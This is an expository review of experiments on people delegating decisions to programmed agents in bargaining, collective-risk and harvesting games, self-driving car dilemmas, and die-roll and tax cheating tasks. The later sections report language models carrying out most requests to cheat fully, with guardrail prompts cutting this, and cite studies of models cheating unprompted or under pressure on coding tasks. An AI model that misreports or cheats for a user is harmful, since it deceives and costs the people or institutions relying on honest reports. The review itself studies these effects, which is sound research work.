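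Agents broke more agreements as the tournaments went on. In a version where one agent needed nothing and the other depended on it, the share of dependent agents that completed their set fell from 55 percent in the first tournament to 30 percent in the second. Some agents now broke promises whatever their partner did, and others broke them to protect themselves against cheats. Most students had not made their agents bargain harder, and some had made them more flexible. Even in the last tournament, most students did not choose the purely self-interested strategy of sending nothing. A later version of the paper, *The development of the strategic behavior of peer designed agents* (2014), reports the same pattern.

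The students did not play the game directly, so the study cannot show that delegation caused the decline. People who trade for themselves may also stop keeping promises after others cheat them. The students' grades depended only on their own agents' scores, which gave them little reason to care about the other agents. Still, the tournaments show that an agent's first program is a poor predictor of how its owner will program it to behave after a few rounds of feedback.

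### Maximising a score

De Melo and colleagues also cite *Can Agent Development Affect Developer's Strategy?* (Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon, 2014) as evidence that programming moves people toward self-interest. But that experiment used a one-player game, so nobody could be selfish at another person's expense.

Players clicked on three doors that gave varying numbers of points. They had 50 unpaid clicks for exploring, then 50 paid ones, and switching doors used up a click. Any door they neglected shrank and eventually vanished. All three doors gave 6 points on average, so the best strategy was to settle on one and let the others vanish, but people tend to waste clicks keeping their options open. Of the 31 students who only played the game, 32 percent never switched doors during the paid clicks, compared with 65 percent of the 48 who played after programming an agent to play it.

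Programming seems to have helped these students concentrate on their score. In a social dilemma where defecting earns a higher score, the same concentration could make people less cooperative without changing how much they care about others. This explains the Colored Trails results less well, because the student-designed agents earned less than people did, so if their designers were trying to maximise their scores, they did it poorly.

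Describing a strategy in words did not have the same effect. Elmalech and colleagues asked 50 Mechanical Turk workers to write down their strategy before playing, and these workers did no better than 50 others who played without doing so. Planning ahead did change behaviour in the bargaining experiments, perhaps because those experiments involved another person to be fair to. Most of the workers were also not programmers, so they may differ from the students in other ways.

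Mash, Lin and Sarne found in *Peer-Design Agents for Reliably Evaluating Distribution of Outcomes in Environments Involving People* that agents written by ordinary people could closely reproduce the spread of behaviour in a population. The idle agents in Colored Trails are therefore not typical of every agent that people write.

People can tell language models what they want in prose instead of code. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and co-authors in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other. If prompts amplify differences between people, delegation could make some people more selfish and others more generous while the average barely changes.

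*Choose Your Agent* (2026) uses a chip-trading game in which players can let an AI delegate make a move without the other players knowing. This secrecy keeps people's feelings about machines from affecting how they respond to offers. But the delegate chooses the move itself, so a hard bargain could reflect the model as easily as the person using it.

### Cars that protect their owners

People can also delegate by buying a machine whose priorities someone else has programmed. Self-driving cars are the best-known case, because a car may have to choose between its passenger and people on the road. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys that asked Americans what a car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. In the first, 76 percent of the 182 respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than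 to kill ten pedestrians. Someone with an equal chance of being any of those eleven people would have a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car minimises deaths, but a 10 in 11 chance if it protects its passenger.

Buyers, however, know that they will be the passenger. In another survey, 259 people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car on a 100-point scale. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them to save more people, and 50 for one that would protect them.

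In a further survey, 267 respondents divided 100 points among ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when respondents judged how moral it was, and 50 when they judged how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it. The median fell to 33 when they considered buying such a car for themselves. This is a social dilemma, because each person is safer in a car that protects its passengers but would like everyone else's car to minimise deaths.

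Making the cooperative program compulsory might deter buyers. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a rule requiring cars to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer cars.

All these figures measure stated preferences. Respondents received 25 cents for answering questions about cars they could not buy and accidents that few of them will ever face. The surveys also did not compare the cars people would choose with how the same people would drive, and in an emergency a driver may swerve to save their own life without thinking. The surveys show that people want cars less altruistic than their own moral standards, but those cars might be no more selfish than the people who buy them.

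Self-protection also has limits. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, randomly assigned participants to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and asked how the car should act. In their first experiment, with 325 participants, passengers were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger. But participants became more willing to do so as the number of pedestrians at risk rose, and across the experiments most participants in every position preferred saving several other people to saving themselves.

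In a further experiment, the researchers used indirect questioning to test whether people were only trying to look good, and rejected that explanation. Their results are compatible with those of Bonnefon and colleagues, since someone can believe a car should sacrifice its passenger and still refuse to buy one that would.

In de Melo and colleagues' vehicle experiments, people programmed their cars to cooperate more than they did as drivers, but cooperating meant giving up air conditioning, not risking their lives. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* against letting owners program how their cars respond to emergencies. They expect owners to favour people like themselves or, more likely, their own families. Each owner would be acting in their own interest, but the roads would be more dangerous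 for everyone.

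## What happens to a shared resource when everyone sends a machine?

A group can do badly even if every delegate is fairly generous. Suppose four tenants want to buy a shared battery, and each has an agent that pays a little toward it every month. If the agents all stop paying slightly too soon, the tenants have less money and no battery. The outcome depends on how the delegates' decisions combine as well as how much each owner is willing to give.

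Researchers have studied this mainly with the collective-risk dilemma, the version of the public goods game that has a target.

### Paying toward a target

Each player starts with 40 units of money and can pay up to 4 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. The target is half of the money the whole group started with, so a fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If the group reaches the target, all players keep the money they have left. If it misses, there is a known risk that they lose it. Nobody gets back what they paid in. A player who pays a total of c can therefore expect to end with

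40 − c if the group reaches the target, or (1 − p) × (40 − c) if it misses,

where p is the risk of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues used groups of six, a target of 120 and a risk of 90 percent. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) used groups of four, a target of 80 and a risk of 50 percent in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*. The table shows how much one player can expect to end with.

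| Player's total payment | Group reaches the target (either version) | Group misses, 90% risk | Group misses, 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

With a 90 percent risk, each player ends with 20 units if everyone pays their fair share, compared with an expected 4 if nobody pays. Everyone therefore has a strong reason to want the group to succeed, and a player whose payment will decide the outcome should pay. But players are also tempted to let others pay, because if five players pay 24 each, the sixth can keep all 40.

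With a 50 percent risk, players again end with 20 units each if they all pay their fair share, but they can also expect 20 if they all pay nothing, so the group gains nothing on average by reaching the target. A player who cares only about average winnings never does better by paying 20 than by paying nothing, whatever the others do. This version is therefore a social dilemma only for people who dislike risk and would rather have 20 units for certain than an even chance of 40 or nothing.

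That makes failure harder to interpret. A group that misses the target at 90 percent risk has almost certainly made a mistake or suffered from free riding, whereas at 50 percent its members may have been willing to gamble. In earlier experiments by Milinski and co-authors, five of ten human groups reached the target at 90 percent risk, and most groups facing lower risks failed.

### Six students and their delegates

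The 2022 experiment took place in Brussels, mostly with university students. In one treatment, participants chose among five ready-made delegates labelled only with letters. Three of these contributed a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units every round. A "compensator" contributed only if the other five players had contributed a total of 10 units or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" delegate only if they had contributed 10 or more. In another treatment, participants configured their own delegates. The researchers also formed groups of three people and three agents, using agents that earlier participants had configured and that had belonged to successful groups.

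| Players | Groups | Groups that reached the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 | 66.7% |
| Six ready-made delegates | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Six configured delegates | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 | 68.8% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues concluded that delegation increases cooperation, partly because it commits people to a plan. There are too few groups to call the increase in group success significant, as Han and colleagues later did. If two more human groups had succeeded, their success rate would have been 83 percent.

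Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts like these, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. That probability is 36 percent when groups using ready-made delegates are compared with the human groups, and 60 percent for groups using configured ones. Combining the two kinds of delegate lowers it to 20 percent, still well above the 5 percent that researchers conventionally require. An experiment would need around 70 groups, or more than 400 people, in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a true rise from 67 to 87 percent.

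Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers took the human groups from their own earlier study instead of randomly assigning people to delegate or play directly. Any difference between the two sets of participants could therefore have affected the result.

Altogether, 138 participants chose or configured a delegate. Those who picked a ready-made delegate chose the most generous one and the reciprocal one more often than a model based on the human groups had predicted, and less often chose the one that never paid. Of the 48 people who configured their own, four built a delegate that never paid, 15 built one that always paid 2, and about 41 percent built some form of compensator.

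It is hard to say how cooperative a compensator is, because it helps when the group falls behind but lets others pay whenever they are willing. Fernández Domingos and colleagues regard such strategies as mostly selfish when people play directly. A group of compensators might reach the target reliably even though each owner hoped the others would pay.

### Who pays for success

The success rates also don't show how unequally the members of a group can pay. Suppose three delegates pay 4 units every round and three never pay. The account reaches 120 in the last round, so the group succeeds, but three owners end with nothing and the other three keep 40 each. If all six had paid 2 every round, the group would have kept the same total and everyone would have ended with 20.

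Payoffs varied more in all three treatments with agents than in the human groups. Han and colleagues suggest this may be one reason most people who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time. Boredom may be another, since participants made a single decision and then watched their delegate play for ten rounds. Those who had configured a delegate were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked a ready-made one.

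In the mixed groups, participants did not know which of their partners were agents. After the game, the researchers asked them whether humans or agents had paid more. In the five groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought humans had paid more, though the agents had paid 0.33 percent more. In the 11 groups that succeeded, 16 of the 33 people thought humans had, though the agents had paid about 8 percent more.

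The researchers interpret the answers from failed groups as a tendency to blame machines for failure. That evidence is weak because it comes from only 15 people and the payments were almost equal. The answers from successful groups are more informative because the agents had paid more, yet about half of their partners still gave humans the credit.

The mixed groups' success rate is also a reason not to expect well-behaved agents to improve a group that includes people. The researchers picked the agents for their record of success, but the mixed groups succeeded about as often as groups of six people.

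### Paying more and missing more often

The 2025 experiment is better suited to testing how delegation affects a group. Terrucha and colleagues recruited 460 people online, formed 115 groups of four and tested both direct play and delegation. They let some groups pay only 0, 2 or 4 units per round, while others could pay any whole number from 0 to 4.

People who delegated filled in a table that determined everything their machine would do. They chose its first-round payment and a strategy for later rounds, which set a payment for each possible rounded average of what the other three had paid in the previous round. They also chose a second strategy of the same form and an amount between 0 and 120 units. The machine switched to the second strategy once the common account reached that amount. People with three payment options had eight settings to fill in, and people with five had 12.

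With three options, groups that delegated contributed significantly more than groups that played directly, averaging 91.78 units in the first game. With five options, the researchers found no significant difference in the total. People who delegated contributed something in a larger share of rounds than direct players with either set of options. VUB, the Brussels university where researcher Tom Lenaerts works, summarised the study as showing that people who delegate contribute more. This holds for how often they contributed, but it holds for the amount only with three options.

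The delegating groups were less successful. In the first game, 42 of 71 reached the target (59 percent), compared with 37 of 44 groups that played directly (84 percent). Most of the gap comes from the groups with five options, where 20 of 22 direct groups succeeded but only about half of the 44 delegating groups did. With three options, the success rates did not differ significantly, even though the delegating groups had contributed more.

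Groups can pay more on average yet succeed less often, because one group's surplus can't make up for another's shortfall. If one group pays 104 units and another pays 72, they average 88, but only the first reaches the target of 80. If both groups pay 80, the average is lower, but both succeed.

Fairly generous programs can also fall short within a single group. Suppose four owners with five payment options all tell their delegates to pay 3 units per round, more than the fair share of 2, until the account reaches 60. After that, three owners have their delegates pay 1 unit per round, while the fourth thinks the 15 units already paid are enough and has the delegate pay nothing more.

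| Rounds | Payments per round | Account at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 | 60 |
| 6 to 10 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 75 |

Three owners have paid their fair share of 20 and the fourth has paid 15, so the group is 5 units short of the target and everyone has a 50 percent chance of losing the rest of their money. People playing directly would have seen 72 units in the account after nine rounds and could have reached the target by paying 2 each in the last round, but the delegates have no instruction to do so.

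Only 16 of the 284 people who delegated programmed their delegates to ignore the group, choosing the same payment for every situation in both strategies. Most delegates still paid nearly the same amount every round, because a payment based on the others' average changes little while that average is steady. Many direct players paid more than 2 units early on and less later, which few delegates did. Unlike direct players, who could respond to the state of the account every round, delegates could do so only once, at their switching point.

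The same lack of precision makes the delegating groups' higher contributions weaker evidence of generosity. Payments beyond the group's 80-unit target help nobody. In the 2022 experiment, the ready-made delegates stopped paying when the group reached the target. In the 2025 experiment, an owner who wanted the delegate to stop there had to set the switching point to 80 and every payment in the second strategy to 0. With three options, the delegating groups averaged almost 12 units more than they needed, so some of the extra was probably wasted.

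Terrucha and colleagues also suggest why direct players did so well with five options. A player who wants to pay less than their share can pay 1 unit instead of nothing, which may annoy the others less and keep them paying.

It isn't clear why delegation went with higher success in one experiment and lower success in the other, because the two differ in group size, risk, setting and how participants programmed their delegates. The difference in the earlier experiment may also have been due to chance. The 2025 experiment deserves more weight on this point because it had more groups and its own direct-play comparison. Its results suggest that owners were willing to pay but were bad at anticipating how their programs would work together.

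### A second chance to program

After the first game, the researchers surprised participants with a second one with the same partners. Because it was a surprise, people could not have cooperated in the first game to win favours in the second. Those who delegated could change their delegate's settings between the games.

People whose delegates had been in failed groups increased their payments, while people from successful groups tended to reduce theirs. With three options, the average account in delegating groups fell from 91.78 to 79.85 units, almost exactly the target. In direct play, groups that had failed in the first game paid in less in the second than groups that had succeeded, and they were less likely to succeed. But that comparison includes only seven failed groups.

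Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate may see a partner's low payments as a programming mistake instead of a betrayal, and so keep trying. But the delegating participants had also seen how everyone else had programmed their machines, so they could tell if a delegate that paid little would have paid more in a different group. Direct players saw only what their partners had paid and earned. The forgiving response could therefore come from seeing other people's intentions, which a group could do without machines by having everyone write down a plan.

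Some of the correction could also have happened by chance. If owners had chosen new settings at random, those who had paid too little would have tended to pay more the next time, and those who had paid too much would have tended to pay less. The changes did not close the gap in success between delegating and direct groups. With five options, 91 percent of direct groups reached the target again in the second game, and delegating groups did significantly worse.

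*Strategically Planned Behavior in Public Good Experiments* reports a similar rise in contributions in a public goods game. People submitted strategies that played against each other in a computer simulation, then revised them twice, and average contributions rose with each revision. Most of the final strategies began by contributing everything, then matched the others' average contribution from the previous period, and stopped cooperating at the end. In contrast, the trading agents that graduate students revised between tournaments became less cooperative, breaking more of their promises. Feedback can therefore make owners' programs either more or less cooperative.

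### Mistakes in programming and mistakes in play

Delegation could also change how well groups do without changing anyone's generosity. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) explores this with a mathematical model of the six-player game at 90 percent risk. In the model, people have the same intentions whether or not they delegate, and only the timing of their mistakes differs.

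Direct players may pay the wrong amount in any round. People who configure a delegate may get any of its four settings wrong, but the machine carries out the program perfectly. People who pick a ready-made delegate can make only one mistake, picking the wrong one. If each decision has a 10 percent chance of error, the chance of making at least one mistake is 65 percent for a direct player over ten rounds, 34 percent for someone who configures a delegate, and 10 percent for someone who picks one. A wrong setting has no effect if the situation it covers never arises, but a wrong choice of delegate can affect every round.

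The model then follows a population of 100 players who tend to copy the strategies of higher earners. The five possible strategies match the ready-made delegates from the 2022 experiment. The researchers calculated how common each strategy becomes in the long run and used this to estimate how often groups would succeed at different error rates.

| Result in the model | Configured delegates | Ready-made delegates |
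|---|---|---|
| Groups succeed more often than in direct play | Up to about 16% errors | Up to about 45% errors |
| Groups pay in more than in direct play | Up to about 10% errors | Up to about 18% errors |
| More people delegate than play directly, if they can choose | Up to about 9% errors | Up to about 38% errors |

When people play directly, even rare mistakes let the strategy of never paying spread quickly, and fewer groups succeed as it becomes more common. The strategy also spreads among people who delegate, but more slowly at first.

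The total a group pays in is a poor guide to whether delegation has helped it. At an error rate of 30 percent, groups with ready-made delegates pay in less than groups of direct players but succeed more often. In the 2025 experiment with three options, delegating groups paid in more without succeeding more often.

In the model, the advantage of delegation depends on two assumptions, one of which is that people are equally likely to make an error when they choose a delegate, adjust a setting or make a payment. Terrucha and colleagues acknowledge that no experimental evidence supports this and use it as a simple starting point. Filling in a table of hypothetical situations may well be harder than deciding how much to pay in the next round.

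The other assumption is that players never notice and correct their own mistakes. In real direct play, someone who pays too little in round four can make up for it in round five, and the 2025 results suggest that people are good at this. A model that allowed such corrections would probably favour direct play more. The prediction that people will prefer ready-made delegates also conflicts with the 2022 survey, in which people who had configured a delegate were more willing to delegate again.

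### Taking from a resource that can run out

These games all ask people to contribute toward a target. People sharing a charged battery or a fishing ground instead take from something that can run out. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes both kinds of game, though only language models play them. In its harvesting game, the resource recovers between rounds, but even a full resource runs out permanently if everyone takes the selfish amount in a single round.

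Small errors can do more damage in harvesting than in the collective-risk dilemma because they build up. Suppose a reserve holds 100 units and grows after each round by a quarter of whatever is left. If four delegates take 5 units each, 80 remain and the reserve grows back to 100. If each takes 6, 76 remain and it recovers only to 95. The delegates then take the same amount from a smaller reserve, so it shrinks faster each round and holds less than 1 unit after eight rounds. In the collective-risk dilemma, an error of 1 unit per round would set the group back by the same amount each time.

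No published experiment appears to have compared people who harvest a depletable resource themselves with people who send machines to do it. Keser and Gardner (1999), in *Strategic behavior of experienced subjects in a common pool resource game*, came close. Sixteen students with experience in game theory played an eight-person harvesting game three times, then wrote strategies that competed in a tournament. Overall behaviour was fairly close to the overuse that game theory predicts for self-interested players, though fewer than 5 percent of individuals followed the predicted strategy. Because the students played first, any change between the two stages could come from practice as well as delegation.

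In more recent experiments, such as the energy-reserve study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the AI agents don't act on behalf of people. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people shared congested roads with language-model agents, in groups of 20 that contained 5, 10 or 15 agents. The participants knew that some of the other drivers were machines, but nobody had delegated to those machines.

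*Defaults* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline for how people play when they make their own decisions. In its game, four people repeatedly decide how many tokens to take from a common resource. The group earns most if each person takes 11, while purely self-interested players would take 18 each. People who played without any suggested amount took about 16.7 on average, far more than was best for the group. Having some participants program a machine to make these requests for them would show whether delegation increases or reduces this overuse.

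## Does the way people give instructions change what they ask for?

In the collective-risk experiments, participants either chose between fixed patterns of payment or filled in a table of payments, whereas someone using a language model can just ask it to make money. The main evidence on whether this difference changes what people ask for comes from 13 experiments in a 2025 study by Köbis and colleagues. These experiments measured cheating rather than cooperation, so their results don't apply directly to a shared battery.

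In the original version of the die-roll task, participants roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person who reports a six is lying, but they can estimate how much a group lies. Out of 600 people, about 100 should roll a six, so if 220 report one, roughly 120 of them are lying. Behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

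Köbis and colleagues instead showed everyone the same ten rolls on a screen: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Because the researchers knew the rolls, they could check each person's reports, not just the group's average. People tend to lie less when the experimenter can see the roll, which may be one reason almost everyone who reported directly was honest.

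### Rules, examples and a dial

The table shows the share of people who were honest and the number of people in each group for the two experiments that compared interfaces. In the optional experiment, the figures for the three interfaces cover only people who chose to delegate.

| How people reported | Honest when delegation was required | Honest when delegation was optional |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with no machine | 95% of 152 | 95% of 205 |
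| By setting explicit rules | 75% of 142 | 77% of 104 |
| By choosing training data | 51% of 150 | 47% of 103 |
| By setting a goal on a dial | 12% of 153 | 16% of 99 |

The difference in honesty between people who gave rules and people who used the dial is about 60 percentage points, far larger than any effect of delegation in the bargaining experiments. But the way the researchers counted honesty exaggerates this difference somewhat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose a setting at random would have been counted as honest 14 percent of the time, about as often as the participants who used the dial were.

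They were not choosing at random, though. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as it allowed. That is roughly 30 to 40 percent of everyone who used it, compared with the 14 percent that random choice would have produced. The pattern held when the researchers relabelled the two ends "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

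Each dial setting gave the machine a target total between 35 and 60, and the machine altered randomly chosen reports until they added up to it, so users never had to decide which rolls to lie about. People who chose training data saw ten rolls but only five of the matching reports. In the partly dishonest set, one of those five was false, a 1 reported as a 6. The researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set would do, and the most common answers were correct, so confusion probably doesn't explain why half the participants chose dishonest examples.

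Honesty fell from 95 to about 75 percent under explicit rules. This surprised the researchers, who had expected that writing a rule to report a 1 as a 6 would feel as dishonest as telling the lie in person. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, since explicit rules leave nothing vague. People may feel less responsible when a machine makes the report, or they may find it easier to write one dishonest rule than to lie repeatedly with the true number in front of them. The study did not include a group that wrote down its rules in advance without a machine, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

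### Who chose to delegate

Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate with the dial or the training data than with the rules, because both make it easier to deny having asked for a lie. But about half of people delegated with each interface.

The interface made a large difference to users' honesty, even though would-be cheats did not seek out the one that suited them best. If those who chose to report for themselves were as honest as the control group, offering everyone the rules would reduce overall honesty from 95 to about 85 percent, while offering everyone the dial would reduce it to about 56 percent.

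### Instructions in ordinary language

A written prompt can be as exact as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. To see how people use that freedom, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write one instruction for a chatbot and another for a human agent on how to report die rolls. The participants also reported rolls themselves, and the researchers randomly picked one of the three results to pay out.

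The researchers asked the people who wrote the instructions what they had wanted the agent to report for each roll. Based on their answers, 589 of the 780 instructions asked for honesty, 81 for partial cheating and 110 for full cheating. About a quarter were dishonest, similar to the share with explicit rules. Independent readers classed 40 percent as dishonest, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating, but this is still less than half the rate of dishonesty on the dial.

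Free-form prompts don't necessarily lead to as much cheating as a dial does. This comparison is weaker than the one between the dial and the rules, because the prompts came from a separate experiment with its own procedure. Before writing anything, participants watched a video of a machine carrying out honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions. The video may have made it harder for them to ask for cheating and still feel innocent. People who type "get me the best result" into a chatbot at home don't see such a video first.

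Participants asked the chatbot and the human for similar amounts of cheating. But each participant wrote instructions for both, so some may have kept the two alike to be consistent. A comparison of separate groups might have found a larger difference.

### What the delegates did with a dishonest request

The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. When a principal asked for full cheating, GPT-4 obeyed 93 percent of the time, while human agents obeyed 42 percent of the time and reported honestly 50 percent.

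The wording of the instructions does not explain this difference. When the researchers gave people the instructions meant for the machine, and gave the machine those meant for people, the results were similar.

A more obedient delegate can therefore increase cheating even if people don't ask for more of it. About 14 percent of the instructions requested full cheating. If human agents carry out 42 percent of those requests, 6 percent of all instructions end in a fully dishonest report. With GPT-4 as the agent, 13 percent do.

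Köbis and colleagues repeated the test with a tax task, in which cheating had a clear victim. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35 percent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. After excluding suspected bots and people whose instructions made no sense, the researchers were left with 695 principals.

This time the principals asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked human agents to. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human agent to declare 85 percent. For someone who earned a dollar, the difference would cost the Red Cross less than one cent. The researchers point out that a gap of two percentage points could still matter across a whole tax system.

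Both kinds of agent were less obedient than in the die-roll task. Human agents carried out 26 percent of requests for full cheating, and GPT-4 carried out 61 percent. Köbis and colleagues report that people and GPT-4 also differed in how they disobeyed, though not in the same way as in the die-roll task. Both declared the full income in 35 percent of cases. In another 39 percent, people declared part of the income, cheating less than they were told to, while GPT-4 did so in only 4 percent.

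### Newer models

Other models behaved much like GPT-4. In another die-roll test, GPT-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each followed 98 percent of requests to cheat fully, and Meta's Llama 3.3 followed 79 percent. In the tax task, all four complied in more than 58 percent of cases.

These rates are for models that are now old. Köbis and colleagues accessed them for the die-roll test in December 2024 and January 2025, and the version of GPT-4 they used was from 2023. Nobody appears to have published the same test on current models.

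Related evidence suggests that results would now depend heavily on the model. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams on a task that gave them a chance to cheat. When a teammate who might have influenced them stayed silent, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, Kimi K3 cheated 83 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. These figures measure cheating on the models' own initiative. A model that never cheats on its own initiative might still cheat when its principal asks, so the figures cannot replace the old compliance rates.

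### Telling the machine not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a guardrail, a short added message, would stop the four models from carrying out requests for full cheating. One message reminded the model that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. A more specific one described inaccurate reporting of the die roll as dishonest. The third was a prohibition: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances".

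They put each message in one of two places. System-level messages were part of the background instructions that a company gives a model and users do not see. User-level messages came at the end of the principal's request.

Forbidding cheating in the user's message worked best. In the die-roll task, it reduced full cheating to 3 percent or less in GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to about 40 percent in Llama 3.3. In the tax task, where the message forbade misreporting income, 0 to 18 percent of requests led to full cheating, depending on the model.

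Messages at the system level did much less. In the die-roll task, none of them reduced the rate of full cheating by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet below about 90 percent. But GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, refused most of the time under all six combinations of wording and placement. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that developers may have trained newer models more strongly to please users.

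The best guardrail, a sentence in the request that forbids cheating on the specific task, is awkward to use. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the study's lead authors, pointed out that someone who intends to cheat has no reason to add such a sentence. A company could add it to every request automatically, as the researchers did, but the company would have to know which task the user had in mind and what cheating on it would look like. A general-purpose assistant may be given thousands of such tasks.

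Newer models may respond differently to such messages too. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Pressure raised the odds of cheating by 76 percent. A "guardian" cue, named after the criminological idea that a watchful person deters crime, lowered them by about 40 percent, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

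Changing the interface can reduce how much cheating people ask for. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested two changes to a goal-setting interface. Telling participants how each setting would make the algorithm behave did not reduce cheating, even though they understood the explanation. Replacing labels such as "maximize profit" with ones such as "maximize cheating" reduced it substantially. People who choose "maximize profit" therefore often know what the machine will do, but they are less willing to choose the same setting when it is labeled as cheating.

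### From cheating to cooperation

Participants in the die-roll task are told to report the number they see, so reporting any other number is a lie, but a player who keeps all 20 tokens in a public goods game breaks no rule. A vague interface may matter less in that game, because a principal can openly ask for a selfish result without asking for a lie. Relabelling would also be harder, since "maximize cheating" accurately describes a false report but would be an odd name for keeping one's own tokens.

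The tax task gives little sign that people would hold back more in a social dilemma, where other players lose money instead of the researchers. Participants rated their support for the Red Cross at 5.7 out of 7 on average, yet 22 percent of their instructions asked for cheating at its expense, compared with 24 percent in the die-roll task. However, a large charity isn't the same as a partner in a game, and the tax task used only written instructions. No one has tested whether people using a dial would ask for less cheating if they knew who would lose money.

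In a social dilemma, the result of an instruction also depends on what everyone else asks for. If every participant in the die-roll task turns the dial to maximum profit, each can earn 60 cents instead of 35. If four players in the public goods game do the same and their delegates contribute nothing, each ends with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they could have had. Earning less might teach these players to turn the dial back, but people who cheat successfully in the die-roll task earn more and so don't get that feedback. In a stag hunt, a delegate told to maximise profit would cooperate if it expected its partner to cooperate.

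Delegation also could not make people much more honest in the die-roll task, because 95 percent of those who reported directly were already honest, so any large effect had to be a decrease. In the dictator game, people who decide for themselves give away less than a third of their money on average, so delegation could make them noticeably more generous or more selfish.

Yasseri and colleagues treat the findings on dishonesty and on cooperation as belonging to different contexts, and results from similar interfaces support this view. People became more generous when they told an agent exactly what to offer in the bargaining experiments of de Melo and colleagues, but less honest when they told a machine exactly what to report in the die-roll task. The interface therefore cannot fully explain why the two sets of findings conflict.

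Results also differed between experiments in which people chose a ready-made delegate. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. In the 2022 collective-risk experiment, people chose the most generous delegate more often than researchers had predicted from how people played for themselves. But a generous delegate in that experiment could protect the person who chose it from losing everything, while an honest delegate in the die-roll task only reduced that person's pay.

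That collective-risk experiment is also one of the few to compare ways of instructing a delegate in a social dilemma. It compared picking a delegate with configuring one, but neither method let people state a vague goal. *Choose Your Agent*, from February 2026, compares AI advisors, coaches and delegates in three-player bargaining, so it varies the AI's role, not how people express their wishes.

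The programme that RC Trust describes is the closest match, but its published results do not separate the four interfaces. No other study from late 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared these interfaces in a cooperation game. A good test would give every interface the same range of outcomes. In the public goods game, for instance, each setting on a dial could represent a contribution between 0 and 20 tokens. Researchers could then compare average contributions without classing every middle setting as partly selfish.

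## Why does delegation push behaviour in both directions?

People who delegate a decision make it earlier, often give up the chance to change course, may leave the details to the machine, and no longer carry it out themselves. Some of these changes could make people more cooperative and others more selfish, so two experiments can get opposite results without either being wrong. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe two competing hypotheses. One is that acting through machines, or dealing with them, makes people more selfish. The other is that it makes people more cooperative by reducing the harm done by emotions such as revenge and fear of betrayal.

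### Deciding before temptation arrives

De Melo and colleagues concluded from their vehicle experiments that people who decide in advance may be less influenced by the immediate reward. Their strategy-method results suggest that planning ahead can have this effect without a machine.

A fixed program also stops its owner from abandoning a cooperative plan in anger or disappointment. In the collective-risk dilemma, people who play directly tend to start by contributing the fair share of 2 units, but do so less and less often as the game goes on. In groups that failed, players contributed zero units more often between the fourth and sixth rounds. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that fear of betrayal may be the cause, but also note that many players wait to see how much the others will contribute.

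A delegate retaliates only if its owner has told it to, and few owners in that study did. About 10 percent of those who configured their own delegates built one that paid more when others paid more.

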